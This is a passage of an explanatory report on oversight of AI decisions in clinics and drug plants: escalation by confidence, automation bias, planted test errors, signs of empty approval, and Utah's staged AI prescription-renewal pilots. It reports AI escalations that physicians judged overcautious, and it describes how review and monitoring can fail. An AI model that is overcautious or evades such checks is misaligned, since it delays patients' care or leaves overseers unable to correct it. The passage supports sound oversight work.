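| A second person, judging independently | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| Nobody: the AI's answer stands | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The last row, calculated from the same averages, shows that the second person resolves about as many disagreements correctly as always following the AI would. The combination beat the AI in some datasets, but on average its main advantage is that a human has agreed to every result. Someone who wants that for legal or ethical reasons can have it without losing accuracy, if they can pay for a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

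The researchers simulated this arrangement by combining answers from people who had worked alone, so nobody has shown that it works as well in a busy clinic. It also fails to catch mistakes that the first person and the AI share, because their agreement closes the case without further review. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice.

Breast screening uses a more cautious rule, under which a suspicion from either reader leads to further discussion. If two readers each miss 10% of cancers and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of cancers will get past both. If they find the same cancers hard to see, nearly 10% could. An AI reader may therefore help if its mistakes differ from a radiologist's. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist plus AI found about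 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a plausible range from no difference to 9% more. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another version of that study, in which the AI was a third reader. The two radiologists couldn't see its results, but a high AI score sent the scan to discussion even if both had passed it.

Under the cautious rule, a prescription renewal would wait until someone else had reviewed it if either the physician or the AI refused it.

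### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Reviewing every case takes a lot of time, so many designers let the AI handle cases in which it is confident and escalate the rest. This can lower the error rate among the cases the AI handles. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), the model got 7.3% of 1,218 test questions wrong, but only 2.6% wrong among the 80% of answers in which it was most confident.

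That is a big improvement for a fifth of the reviewing work. But the 2.6% amounts to 25 of the model's about 89 errors, so more than a quarter would have gone through unchecked. To let no errors through unchecked, a company would have had to accept only the most confident 35% of answers and review the other 65%.

The people who receive the escalated cases may judge them differently than they would have without an AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 American clinicians. Each clinician read descriptions of hospital patients who were short of breath and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. An AI estimated how likely each condition was. One group saw all of its estimates. For the other group, the software withheld the wrong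 ones and showed a message that the model "defers to you".

| On decisions the AI got wrong | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician without AI | 62% | 31% |
| AI shows its wrong estimate | 50% | 41% |
| AI withholds the estimate | 55% | 42% |

Withholding bad advice recovered some of the lost accuracy, though the remaining gap between 55% and 62% could be due to chance. The rise in missed treatments is harder to attribute to chance. When the AI gave no advice about a condition, clinicians seem to have assumed the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that a lack of advice didn't mean this. Clinicians who had used such tools before were less affected, but they also differed in other ways, such as being more likely to be physicians.

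The researchers used the correct answers to decide which advice to withhold. A real system wouldn't have those answers, so it would let some bad advice through. A message explaining why the case needs a person, such as "no kidney test since March", would probably be safer than one saying only that the AI has no opinion, though the experiment didn't test such explanations.

### When the model is confidently wrong

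Confidence scores come from patterns in the model's training data. They work well for blurry pictures and borderline cases, where those patterns conflict, but badly when the model lacks a crucial fact or when a new kind of case resembles a familiar one.

Suppose 50 of 10,000 renewals are wrong because a hospital stopped the drug and the pharmacy database doesn't show it. The model's confidence scores should then be no lower for these 50 than for the others. Sending a physician the 20% of renewals with the lowest scores would catch about ten of the errors, the same as sending a random 20%. It could catch fewer if the affected patients have unusually tidy pharmacy histories.

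In the German screening program, the software tagged 154,891 scans in the AI group as normal. Radiologists read them anyway and found cancer in 20, or about one in 7,700. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that even if nobody had read those scans, screening with AI would still have found more cancers than screening without it. But 20 is a minimum, because it leaves out any cancers that the radiologists also missed. The radiologists could see the "normal" tag, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans without a tag.

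A designer can limit the damage by having people review some cases regardless of their score. In the Swedish trial by Gommers and colleagues, one radiologist still read each low-risk scan. A prescription renewal service could have a person review every request for a blood thinner, whatever the model's confidence score, and a random sample of the rest.

### Planting known errors

Airports test their baggage screeners by projecting pictures of guns and explosives onto X-rays of real bags. Screeners who spot a fake image learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain. A drug plant could similarly test its reviewers by inserting false batch numbers into AI-written records, and a clinic could add invented patients to the renewal queue.

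Planted errors may also keep people alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search screens full of the letter L for an occasional T. People miss more targets when targets are rare, but the students found more of the real Ts when the researchers had mixed in extra ones and pointed them out afterward. False alarms stayed rare. But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the researchers had planted it. A drug factory that tests its reviewers only with wrong batch numbers may therefore help them catch that error more than others.

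*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reported less encouraging results. It compared two people reading each image with one person reading half as many real images plus many planted targets, which kept the workload the same. In the more realistic of its two experiments, planting targets increased both correct detections and false alarms. Participants became more willing to report a target, but not clearly better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a clinical trial.

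A fair test of reviewers must therefore count false alarms too, since someone who rejects everything catches every planted error. Gan and Gan use a standard measure of how well a person tells good from bad:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of good outputs rejected)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and rejects 5% of good outputs has a *d′* of about 1.64, as does one who catches 79% and rejects 20%. Both distinguish errors from good outputs equally well, and the second catches more errors only because they are more willing to reject outputs.

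These tests need many planted errors. Even with 100, the first reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Ten are too few to judge one person fairly, but a manager can pool results across a team or over several months.

Testing people with and without the AI is also worthwhile, because good results with it may hide how little they could do alone. In a hypothetical example based on a model of how skills fade, Gan and Gan calculate that an organization with an excellent automated checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails, because staff get no practice. A hospital could easily make the same comparison.

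Whoever plants an error must also be able to remove it, because a cracked vial that nobody retrieves could end up in the batch. An invented patient carries less of this risk, since there is no one to collect the drug.

### Checking a sample afterward

In this design the AI acts, and a person later reviews some of its decisions. This takes little staff time. Reviewers can estimate how often the AI is wrong if they sample decisions at random and judge each case before seeing what the AI did. Reviewing complaints or low-confidence cases instead may find more errors per hour, but it doesn't give the overall error rate.

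Checking a small sample reveals a large rise in the error rate sooner than a small one. Suppose a clinic checks 100 renewals a week and its reviewers recognize every error they see. If an update raises the error rate from 0.1% to 2%, the first week's sample has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. If the rate only triples, to 0.3%, the chance is 26%, and reviewers could easily mistake a single error for bad luck.

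The main weakness of sampling is that a patient may already have taken the wrong tablet by the time a reviewer finds the error. Sampling suits decisions that someone can reverse before they do harm, which is often possible in drug factories. A batch usually waits in storage for its test results, so an inspector who finds a cracked vial the next day can still stop the rest of the batch from leaving.

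### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

Explanations mostly make AI advice more persuasive. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants received written explanations with the AI's advice. The explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations were useful overall because the AI was usually right, but there was no sign that they helped participants tell good advice from bad.

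People who don't know AI well may be especially easy to convince. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations led participants without AI experience to accept a wrong suggestion in 73.3% of cases, compared with 36.9% for experienced participants. Bar charts misled the experienced group most often. This comparison was descriptive rather than a formal test, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that no format worked best for everyone.

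Links to evidence should help because readers can check them, but *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that few people open the sources, even in studies where links reduced reliance on wrong answers. The same paper cites experiments in which people followed bad advice less often when the AI communicated its uncertainty, though this would help little when a model expresses high confidence in a wrong answer.

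A more promising approach is to give reviewers specific things to check. Dreamer, the consultant in O'Connell's interview, would have them ask whether a cited reference exists, whether it supports the statement, and whether the requirement applies to the product and process under review. A quality manager can answer these questions without judging how convincing the text sounds.

### Signs of empty approval

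No single measure is enough to tell whether people are really reviewing the AI's recommendations. A suspicious result on any one measure could have an innocent explanation, so a manager needs a second measure to rule it out.

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Most approvals take a few seconds | The cases are simple | Whether people slow down on planted errors |
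| Override rate | It falls toward zero | The AI has improved | The share of planted errors caught |
| Planted errors caught | The share is low | The test was too small or unrealistic | A larger test, with and without the AI |
| Results by site | One site never has a serious case | The site does safer work | An independent review of that site's cases |

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it is also the easiest to misread because it depends on both the AI's accuracy and the physicians' care. Suppose an AI gets 400 of 10,000 renewals wrong. Physicians catch half of the errors and wrongly reject 2% of the good renewals, which makes 392 overrides. A year later, there are only about 250 overrides per 10,000 renewals. If the AI now makes 100 errors and the physicians are as careful as before, they override 248 renewals and miss 50 errors. If the AI hasn't changed, but the physicians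 catch only a quarter of its errors and wrongly reject 1.5% of the good renewals, they override 244 and miss 300 errors. The override rates are nearly identical, but six times as many errors reach patients in the second case. Planted errors would distinguish the two cases, because the physicians would catch half of them in the first case and a quarter in the second.

A high override rate doesn't prove that review is good either. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* who got no explanations rejected about 30% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice. If an AI is right 80% of the time, reviewers with these rejection rates would be mistaken in about three out of four overrides.

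Counting overrides also misses advice that people partly follow. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians chose how much fluid to give and how much of a drug that raises blood pressure. When the advice was poor, those who saw it picked a plan next to a recommended one 39% of the time, compared with 26% for clinicians without AI, though that difference may be due to chance. A log with only "accepted" and "rejected" would record those plans as independent decisions, so it should also store the AI's recommendation and the final dose.

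### Single cases and the whole process

Someone who approves cases one by one and someone who supervises the whole process find different errors.

| Error | Reviewer of single cases | Supervisor of the process |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong patient name or batch number | Likely to find it by comparing records | Unlikely to see it |
| A fact missing from the record | Can find it if they know the patient or have the chart | Can find it only if many records lack the same fact |
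| Risk ratings that are slightly too low at one site | Each rating looks plausible | Can see it by comparing sites |
| A model that gets worse after an update | May notice after many cases | Can see it by comparing results before and after |
| A rare and unusual case | Can find it if something looks odd | Cannot see it in the averages |

The European company that found its deviation tool's mistake by comparing sites had plenty of single-case review but, until then, too little comparison across cases. Too little single-case review would also be dangerous, because a prescription renewal service with an excellent average could still give one patient a drug that interacts fatally with another. Single-case review is worth the time when errors are rare, severe and visible in the record. When errors are subtle and repeated, reviewers will probably find more in an hour of comparing 1,000 results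 than in an hour of approving 30.

### Reviewing a vial line

Suppose a plant fills 500,000 vials at 10,000 an hour, and an AI model inspects them. These figures are invented, and a real plant would set its own from its test results.

The model accepts or rejects most vials and marks 0.2% as undecided. The machine moves these 1,000 vials to a separate tray. An inspector sees the photographs from every camera, without the model's score, and can hold the vial up to a lamp. After the inspector has chosen "accept" or "reject", the screen shows the area the model flagged, and the inspector may change the answer from "accept" to "reject" but not the other way. At ten seconds a vial, the review takes just under three hours.

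A second inspector checks 3,000 vials drawn at random from those the model accepted, because defective vials that the model confidently accepted would not be in the first tray. The plant mixes in 50 defective vials marked with hidden codes. Their defects include cracks, particles and wrong fill levels. The plant removes and counts all 50 before anyone can release the batch.

For every vial, the system stores the photographs, the model version, the score and the result. If a person checked the vial, it also stores the inspector's name, both answers, the time taken and the reason for any change. Results by type of defect matter more than a single average, since a model could be excellent at finding low fill levels and poor at finding cracks. The draft Annex 22 from PIC/S and the EU would have manufacturers test such groups separately where applicable.

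Once an hour, the plant also runs a set of known defective vials past the cameras. The line stops if:

- the model accepts a cracked vial from the test set;
- the second inspector finds a dangerous defect that the model had accepted;
- the lighting or the brightness of the pictures moves outside its limits;
- the number of rejects leaves its normal range;
- someone changes the vial, the solution, a camera or the model without an assessment of whether it needs new tests.

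If the model inspects 10,000 vials an hour and normally rejects 1% of them, it will reject about 100 an hour, and chance alone will rarely take that number below 70 or above 130. The line should stop if the number falls to 40 or rises to 200. A fall could mean that a dirty lens is hiding cracks, even though it would look like an improvement in quality.

After a stop, the plant quarantines every vial inspected since the last successful test. With hourly tests, that is about 10,000 vials, which one inspector could recheck in about 28 hours at ten seconds each. If the plant had tested the model only at the start of the batch, it might have to recheck all 500,000. Any operator should be able to stop the line without permission, but only the quality unit should restart it, and only after someone has found the cause.

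## How can AI be given more authority in patient care step by step?

A few medical devices already give a diagnosis that no clinician checks. Their makers got permission by keeping the task narrow, with one kind of image, a short list of possible answers, and a person to handle doubtful cases. Utah is trying a broader use of AI, in prescribing, and reduces human review in stages as evidence accumulates.

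### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but treatment works well if doctors find it early. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first device to screen for the condition without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result.

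Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the device, published the main trial with colleagues in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures after a few hours of training. An outside reading center in Wisconsin judged each patient's eyes from better images than the software had. Before the trial, the researchers set minimum targets of 85% for detecting disease and 82.5% for clearing healthy patients. Among the 819 patients they could analyze, the device caught 173 of 198 with more than mild disease (87%) and cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%).

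The device therefore cleared 581 people, of whom 25, or about 4%, had disease that needed a specialist. That error rate is tolerable because the disease usually progresses slowly and patients are due for another test in a year, but it would be unacceptable for a one-time test. Positive results go to a specialist, so the AI's result is final only when it is negative.

The FDA permitted the device only for adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinics should not use it for people who have blurred vision or floaters, or who have had laser treatment or injections in the eye. Nor should clinics use it for pregnant women, because retinopathy can worsen too quickly during pregnancy for a yearly test.

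The strongest argument for such a device is that many patients never see an eye doctor. In a randomized trial published by Wolf and colleagues in 2024, all the young people offered an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist. Many of them were below the FDA's minimum age for the device, so the trial is better evidence about access than about accuracy in the approved group. The device is now called LumineticsCore, and the FDA has since cleared competitors, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022.

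### Chest X-rays with nothing to report

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It issues a report only when it is highly confident that the image is normal, and radiologists read the rest.

Plesner and colleagues tested it in 2023 on stored X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Specialist radiologists judged 1,100 of the images abnormal, and the software held back 1,090 of them. The radiologists' original reports identified only 72% of the abnormal images, although a busy radiologist may leave out a trivial finding on purpose.

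Because the software was this cautious, it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images and would have saved radiologists less than a tenth of their reading. It also cleared ten abnormal images, so about one in 13 of its "normal" reports would have been wrong. Whether those errors matter depends on what it missed, and only one of the ten was a critical finding. The study used old images, so no patient's care depended on the result. As of 2025, the FDA had not authorized a comparable product for chest X-rays.

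Both devices refer cases to a person when the software finds them suspicious or can't judge them, but they differ in how often they do so. ChestLink refers most of its images, and its maker could make it far more useful by lowering the confidence it needs to clear one. That would also give it more authority, so a regulator has to decide whether the maker may make this change without asking for permission again.

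### Approving a change before it happens

A company that significantly changes a medical device normally needs new permission from the FDA. This is awkward for AI developers, who may want to retrain their models every few months. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes the changes it plans to make when it first applies. If a later update follows the plan, the company can release it without another application.

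The FDA's guidance, finalized in December 2024, gives such a plan three parts. The company first describes each change it intends to make. It then sets out how it will make and test the change, including the data it will use and the results the new version must achieve before going on the market. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

Suppose the maker of an eye test wants its software to work with a second camera. Its plan could require the software to reach the same accuracy on 500 patients photographed with that camera. The FDA can judge this plan in advance because the task, the patients and the clinic's role all stay the same.

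A reduction in human review is harder to allow under the guidance, because changes are expected to keep a device within its intended use. If software authorized to help a radiologist read X-rays reported them alone, its role would be different, so its maker would almost certainly need a new application. The maker would also need different evidence, since a trial of radiologists using the software doesn't measure how the software performs by itself.

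A plan could more plausibly adjust the scope of authority that the FDA has already granted. If a device may clear normal X-rays without a radiologist, the plan might let it clear 15% of images instead of 8%, as long as it misses no more abnormal images than before in a new test. Even then, the FDA would probably want tight limits, because each time the threshold is lowered, radiologists stop reading the next most difficult group of images.

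### Doctronic's three phases

Utah controls its pilots through contracts with the companies rather than through such a plan. The full terms for Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the agreement is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | When a physician reviews the renewal | Share reviewed |
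|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Before it goes to the pharmacy | All |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Afterward | All |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Afterward | 5–10% each month |

The agreement applies the first phase to "the first 250 patients processed through the system" and has no separate count for each drug class. Medical Economics (2026) mistakenly reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each class, which would have required more than 2,000 reviews because the drug list has at least nine classes. With 192 drugs on the list, 250 patients average little more than one per drug, and some drugs may not come up at all.

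Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase. But under the agreement, physicians must check all 1,000 patients' renewals in that phase, and sampling starts only in the third.

The agreement also requires patients to upload a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. If pharmacy records show a newer prescription with a different dose, the software must pass the case to a physician. It must also ask about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and any laboratory tests that are due. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI.

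Each renewal can still carry a physician's name. The agreement protects the named prescriber from state licensing action for relying on the AI, if they don't deal directly with the patient. In the third phase, a bottle could therefore show the name of a physician who has never seen the case. This may be convenient for pharmacies, but it misleads patients about who made the decision.

The agreement's weakest part is its criteria for letting the company move to the next phase. It lists benchmarks for each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how often pharmacists escalate a case, but sets no required level for any of them. Some have little to do with safety. A careless system could do well on the share of requests that the AI approves, which is a benchmark from the first phase, and on patient satisfaction, which becomes one in the third.

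In April 2026 the state told the medical licensing board that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before the second phase can begin, so 250 patients is only a minimum. The state can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason. But without a pass mark, the company and its critics can't know beforehand what result would count as a failure.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives its main figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for instance when a patient needed new lab tests. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information before approving the other 9%.

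Some reports give the agreement rate as 97% instead, and both numbers are correct. When the first physician asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
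| First physician wanted more information, but the second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither physician found renewal appropriate on the information gathered | 22 |
| AI escalated and the physician agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| AI escalated and the physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The 91% figure is the better measure of how often one physician accepts the AI's recommendation. The 97% figure depends on a second opinion that could only raise the score, because the second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had hesitated. If the first physician approved a renewal too quickly, the second would never see it. A fairer check would also give the second physician a random sample of the approved cases.

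Disagreement also doesn't always mean the AI was wrong. Two careful physicians can differ over whether a patient needs a blood test first, and the state's data sheet reports that when one physician requested a test, a second usually disagreed. Slides from the State of Utah describe the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild. By about the third month, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state.

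The bigger problem is that the physicians who judged the renewals worked for Doctronic and relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed the same facts it did. The state has begun an independent review, which should be more informative if the reviewers get fuller records.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests now that it knows some escalations were overcautious. The state is less eager to loosen it and called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Each of those 87 patients waited for a physician unnecessarily, but the state's caution is sensible because the results so far cover only the cautious version. A looser version would make different decisions on the cases that were hardest to judge, so it should go through its own period of prior review.

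There is even less evidence of benefit. When the pilot started, the Utah Department of Commerce promised in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) to track whether patients took their medicines more regularly and how costs changed. About three months later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had only anecdotes about convenience, 24-hour service and help in several languages, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

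### What doctors objected to

In an April 20, 2026 letter calling for a halt to the pilot, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs. A patient who keeps renewing a prescription without such a decision may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that a physician still approved every renewal and that the program therefore already met the normal standard of care. This answers the objection only for the first phase, and the board was worried about later phases. Officials invited the board to review the pilot's data and future proposals, and the two sides later set up a joint working group.

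Other groups raised similar concerns. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Public Citizen (2026) warned that such pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous." This accurately describes the third phase, but moving to episodic review is the purpose of the experiment. That change counts against the pilot only if the evidence from the earlier phases doesn't justify it.

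Drug Topics (2026) raises the more specific objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, but the AI can't. This is a good point, and the state could easily address it by requiring a recent reading from a pharmacy or home monitor before the AI may renew the drug.

Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had questioned several drugs on the pilot's list, and in May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) responded by proposing to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, it proposed asking patients about bleeding before each refill and sending any worrying answer to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days. Patients would see a physician at about day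 90 and twice a year after that, and would need current laboratory results on file.

Clinical experts had vetted the drug list before the launch and left flecainide on it. The problem probably couldn't have shown up in the early results, because very few of the first patients would have been taking flecainide. People who understood the drug found the problem by reading the list.

In the same memo, the office considered requiring access to each patient's medical record but decided against a strict requirement, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and document the reason if they decline. This is a reasonable compromise for a cholesterol pill. For blood thinners, the state went further and asked for the laboratory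 results.

Utah could waive only its own rules, and the agreement leaves federal law in force. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA had signaled it didn't plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends on a decision the FDA could reverse. That is a much weaker basis than an authorization like the one for the eye test, for which the FDA examined a trial.

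### Legion and Nolla

By October 2026, Utah had four such pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The later agreements fix some of the weaknesses in Doctronic's agreement.

Legion renews psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants, for patients already taking them. It may not change doses or renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. The software must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. To meet the Utah Department of Commerce's standards, the AI must have physicians' agreement on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review beforehand, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterward. After that, requests are sampled at random each month.

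Doctronic's early results, whether 91% or 97%, would have failed the first of those tests. The two pilots may count disagreements differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows how much the lack of a pass mark can matter.

Legion's test isn't very strict either. To score above 98%, the AI can have at most four disagreements in 250 requests. A system that physicians would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run has about a one-in-eight chance of passing. The test also counts a dispute over a follow-up date the same as a dangerous renewal, so it needs a separate limit for serious errors.

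Nolla's AI goes beyond renewals and issues first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions after the AI makes them, up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on. The AI has to recognize the condition as well as choose a drug, which is harder than continuing a doctor's treatment. But it can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and most mistakes with those are less dangerous than a mistake with a blood thinner.

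The state also wrote Nolla's contract more carefully. Doctronic's terms of service had disclaimed malpractice liability, and officials objected only after the launch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm its AI causes and required it to submit its terms for review before it started. The agreement also provides for state-vetted outside auditors.

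No pilot is publicly known to have moved past its first stage. Doctronic was still in Phase 1 after seven months, and Nolla started only in October. The approach will not really be tested until an AI's prescriptions reach pharmacies before a physician has seen them.

### How much can a stage prove?

Suppose physicians review *n* cases and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because the AI may have been lucky. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is

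(1 − *p*)^*n*

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A clean record of 100 cases therefore gives an upper limit of 3%, 250 cases give 1.2%, and 1,000 give 0.3%. For the Utah pilots, counting one decision per patient, the limits are:

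| Pilot | Reviewed before release | Limit after that stage | Reviewed afterward | Limit after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 | 1.2% | 1,000 | 0.24% |
| Legion | 250 | 1.2% | 1,000 | 0.24% |
| Nolla | 100 | 3% | 400 | 0.6% |

These are the best results the stages could produce. A single serious error raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so with one error in 250 cases, the true rate could be as high as 1.9%.

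The calculation assumes that reviewers would notice every serious error. If they notice only a share *d* of them, the limit becomes 3/(*nd*), so if they caught half, Doctronic's limit would double from 1.2% to 2.4%. For errors that no reviewer can see, such as those caused by a diagnosis missing from the record, *d* is zero, and no number of clean cases can set a limit on how often they occur.

Later cases must also resemble earlier ones, but a chatbot's early users may be younger and healthier than later ones. The limits in the last column hold only if the company made no important change to the software between stages. The cases must also be independent, so three renewals for one patient provide less evidence than one renewal for each of three patients, because a single missing fact about that patient could make all three wrong.

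An average error rate across many drugs can hide a high error rate for a dangerous one. If 12 of the first 250 patients take a blood thinner and the AI makes no mistakes with them, its error rate for that group could still be as high as 22%. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 25% because it is less accurate for small numbers.) The state's extra rules for blood thinners therefore make sense whatever the overall results are.

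The limit also helps estimate the risk of the next stage. After a clean first phase, up to 1.2% of Doctronic's next 1,000 renewals could be seriously wrong, affecting up to 12 patients. The figure is the same for Nolla, whose first stage is smaller, because 3% of 400 is also 12. Physicians would review all of these cases soon afterward and could warn the patients.

The third phase is a much bigger step because it has no fixed size and physicians review at most 10% of the renewals. At an error rate of 0.24%, a service that handled 100,000 renewals a year would make 240 serious errors, and physicians would see at most about 24 of them. The real rate may be far lower, but sampling would take a long time to establish that. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, physicians would need to check 30,000 renewals without finding a serious error. If the service handled 2,000 renewals a month and they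 checked 5%, this would take 25 years.

The AI should be compared with physicians, who also make mistakes with renewals, so it need not be shown to make fewer than one error in 10,000. No one has measured how often physicians in Utah make these mistakes, so the state should have outside experts review a few thousand ordinary renewals in the same way to find out whether 0.24% is good or bad.

### Planning a sound step

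These calculations suggest how a state could design a step. One example is a service that would renew one cholesterol drug at an unchanged dose for adults with recent blood tests on file. The numbers below are invented, but a regulator could choose its own in the same way.

The AI's authority starts with a narrow range of drugs, because the same number of cases then gives stronger evidence about each one. Six hundred error-free cases of one drug put an upper limit of 0.5% on the error rate for that drug, but spread over 192 drugs, they come to only about three cases each. The service could add drugs later, beginning with those that have similar risks.

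The state would then publish the pass mark before the first patient. It might require no serious errors in 600 cases. That alone could be too harsh, since a good system that makes one serious error in 2,000 cases would fail about a quarter of the time. The rule could therefore allow one serious error if the next 350 cases have none. This raises the good system's chance of passing from 74% to 93%. It also raises the chance of passing a system with a serious error rate of 0.5%, from 5% to about 7.5%, which seems an acceptable trade-off. The state must set the rule for the extra 350 cases before it sees any errors.

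Physicians with no stake in the company would judge the cases. They would have the full medical record and decide before seeing the AI's answer. Planted errors would show how many mistakes they catch. Utah could draw on the outside experts in its Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network*, who review proposals and help set standards of evidence.

The size of the next stage can follow from the results. If the state is willing to risk at most *K* wrong renewals, and *n* cases have been clean, the next stage should contain no more than

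*K* × *n*/3

renewals. With *K* at 10 and 600 clean cases, that is 2,000. If physicians review all of those afterward and find nothing serious, the total rises to 2,600 and the following stage can have about 8,700. If they then check only a tenth of those 8,700, they add just 870 cases to the evidence, and the service can't grow much further until they have checked more. A company that wants to expand quickly would have a reason to pay for more review.

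At every step, the software should send a physician any case with a missing test, a new diagnosis or a conflicting prescription, and the company must have enough physicians to answer within a day or so. If they take a week, patients run out of pills and the company has a reason to make the software send them fewer cases.

The last requirement is a way to return to an earlier stage, with triggers known in advance. A serious error with a drug would return that drug to prior review until someone had found the cause. An important update to the model would do the same, unless the new version had first passed a test on fresh cases while the old one stayed in use. Utah can already cancel Doctronic's agreement, but that is a drastic response to a problem with one drug, and officials may hesitate to use it when a return to the previous stage would be easier to order.

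It also has to help patients who already have the wrong drug. The AI could issue 30-day supplies at first, although Doctronic's agreement permits up to 90 days, and the company could keep a list of the patients whose renewals each version of the AI approved. If a physician then found a serious error, staff could call the other patients it might affect within the same week.

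## How can AI be given more authority in drug manufacturing step by step?

Utah had to invent a procedure for handing prescription renewals to an AI in stages. Drug manufacturers already have similar procedures, because regulators have long let them agree in advance on changes to a factory process. Although nobody wrote these procedures for AI, a manufacturer could use them for staged autonomy, which means letting an AI decide more on its own in steps that each depend on evidence from the last.

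### Agreeing on changes in advance

A company that applies to sell a drug must describe how it will make the drug, and many later changes to the process need a regulator's permission. If the drug is sold worldwide, a change may need permission from dozens of countries. In 2020, getting even a simple change approved everywhere could take more than five years, according to ISPE's *ICH Q12 Transformational Product Life Cycle Management*. If every update to an AI inspection model took that long to approve, a manufacturer would probably stop updating the model.

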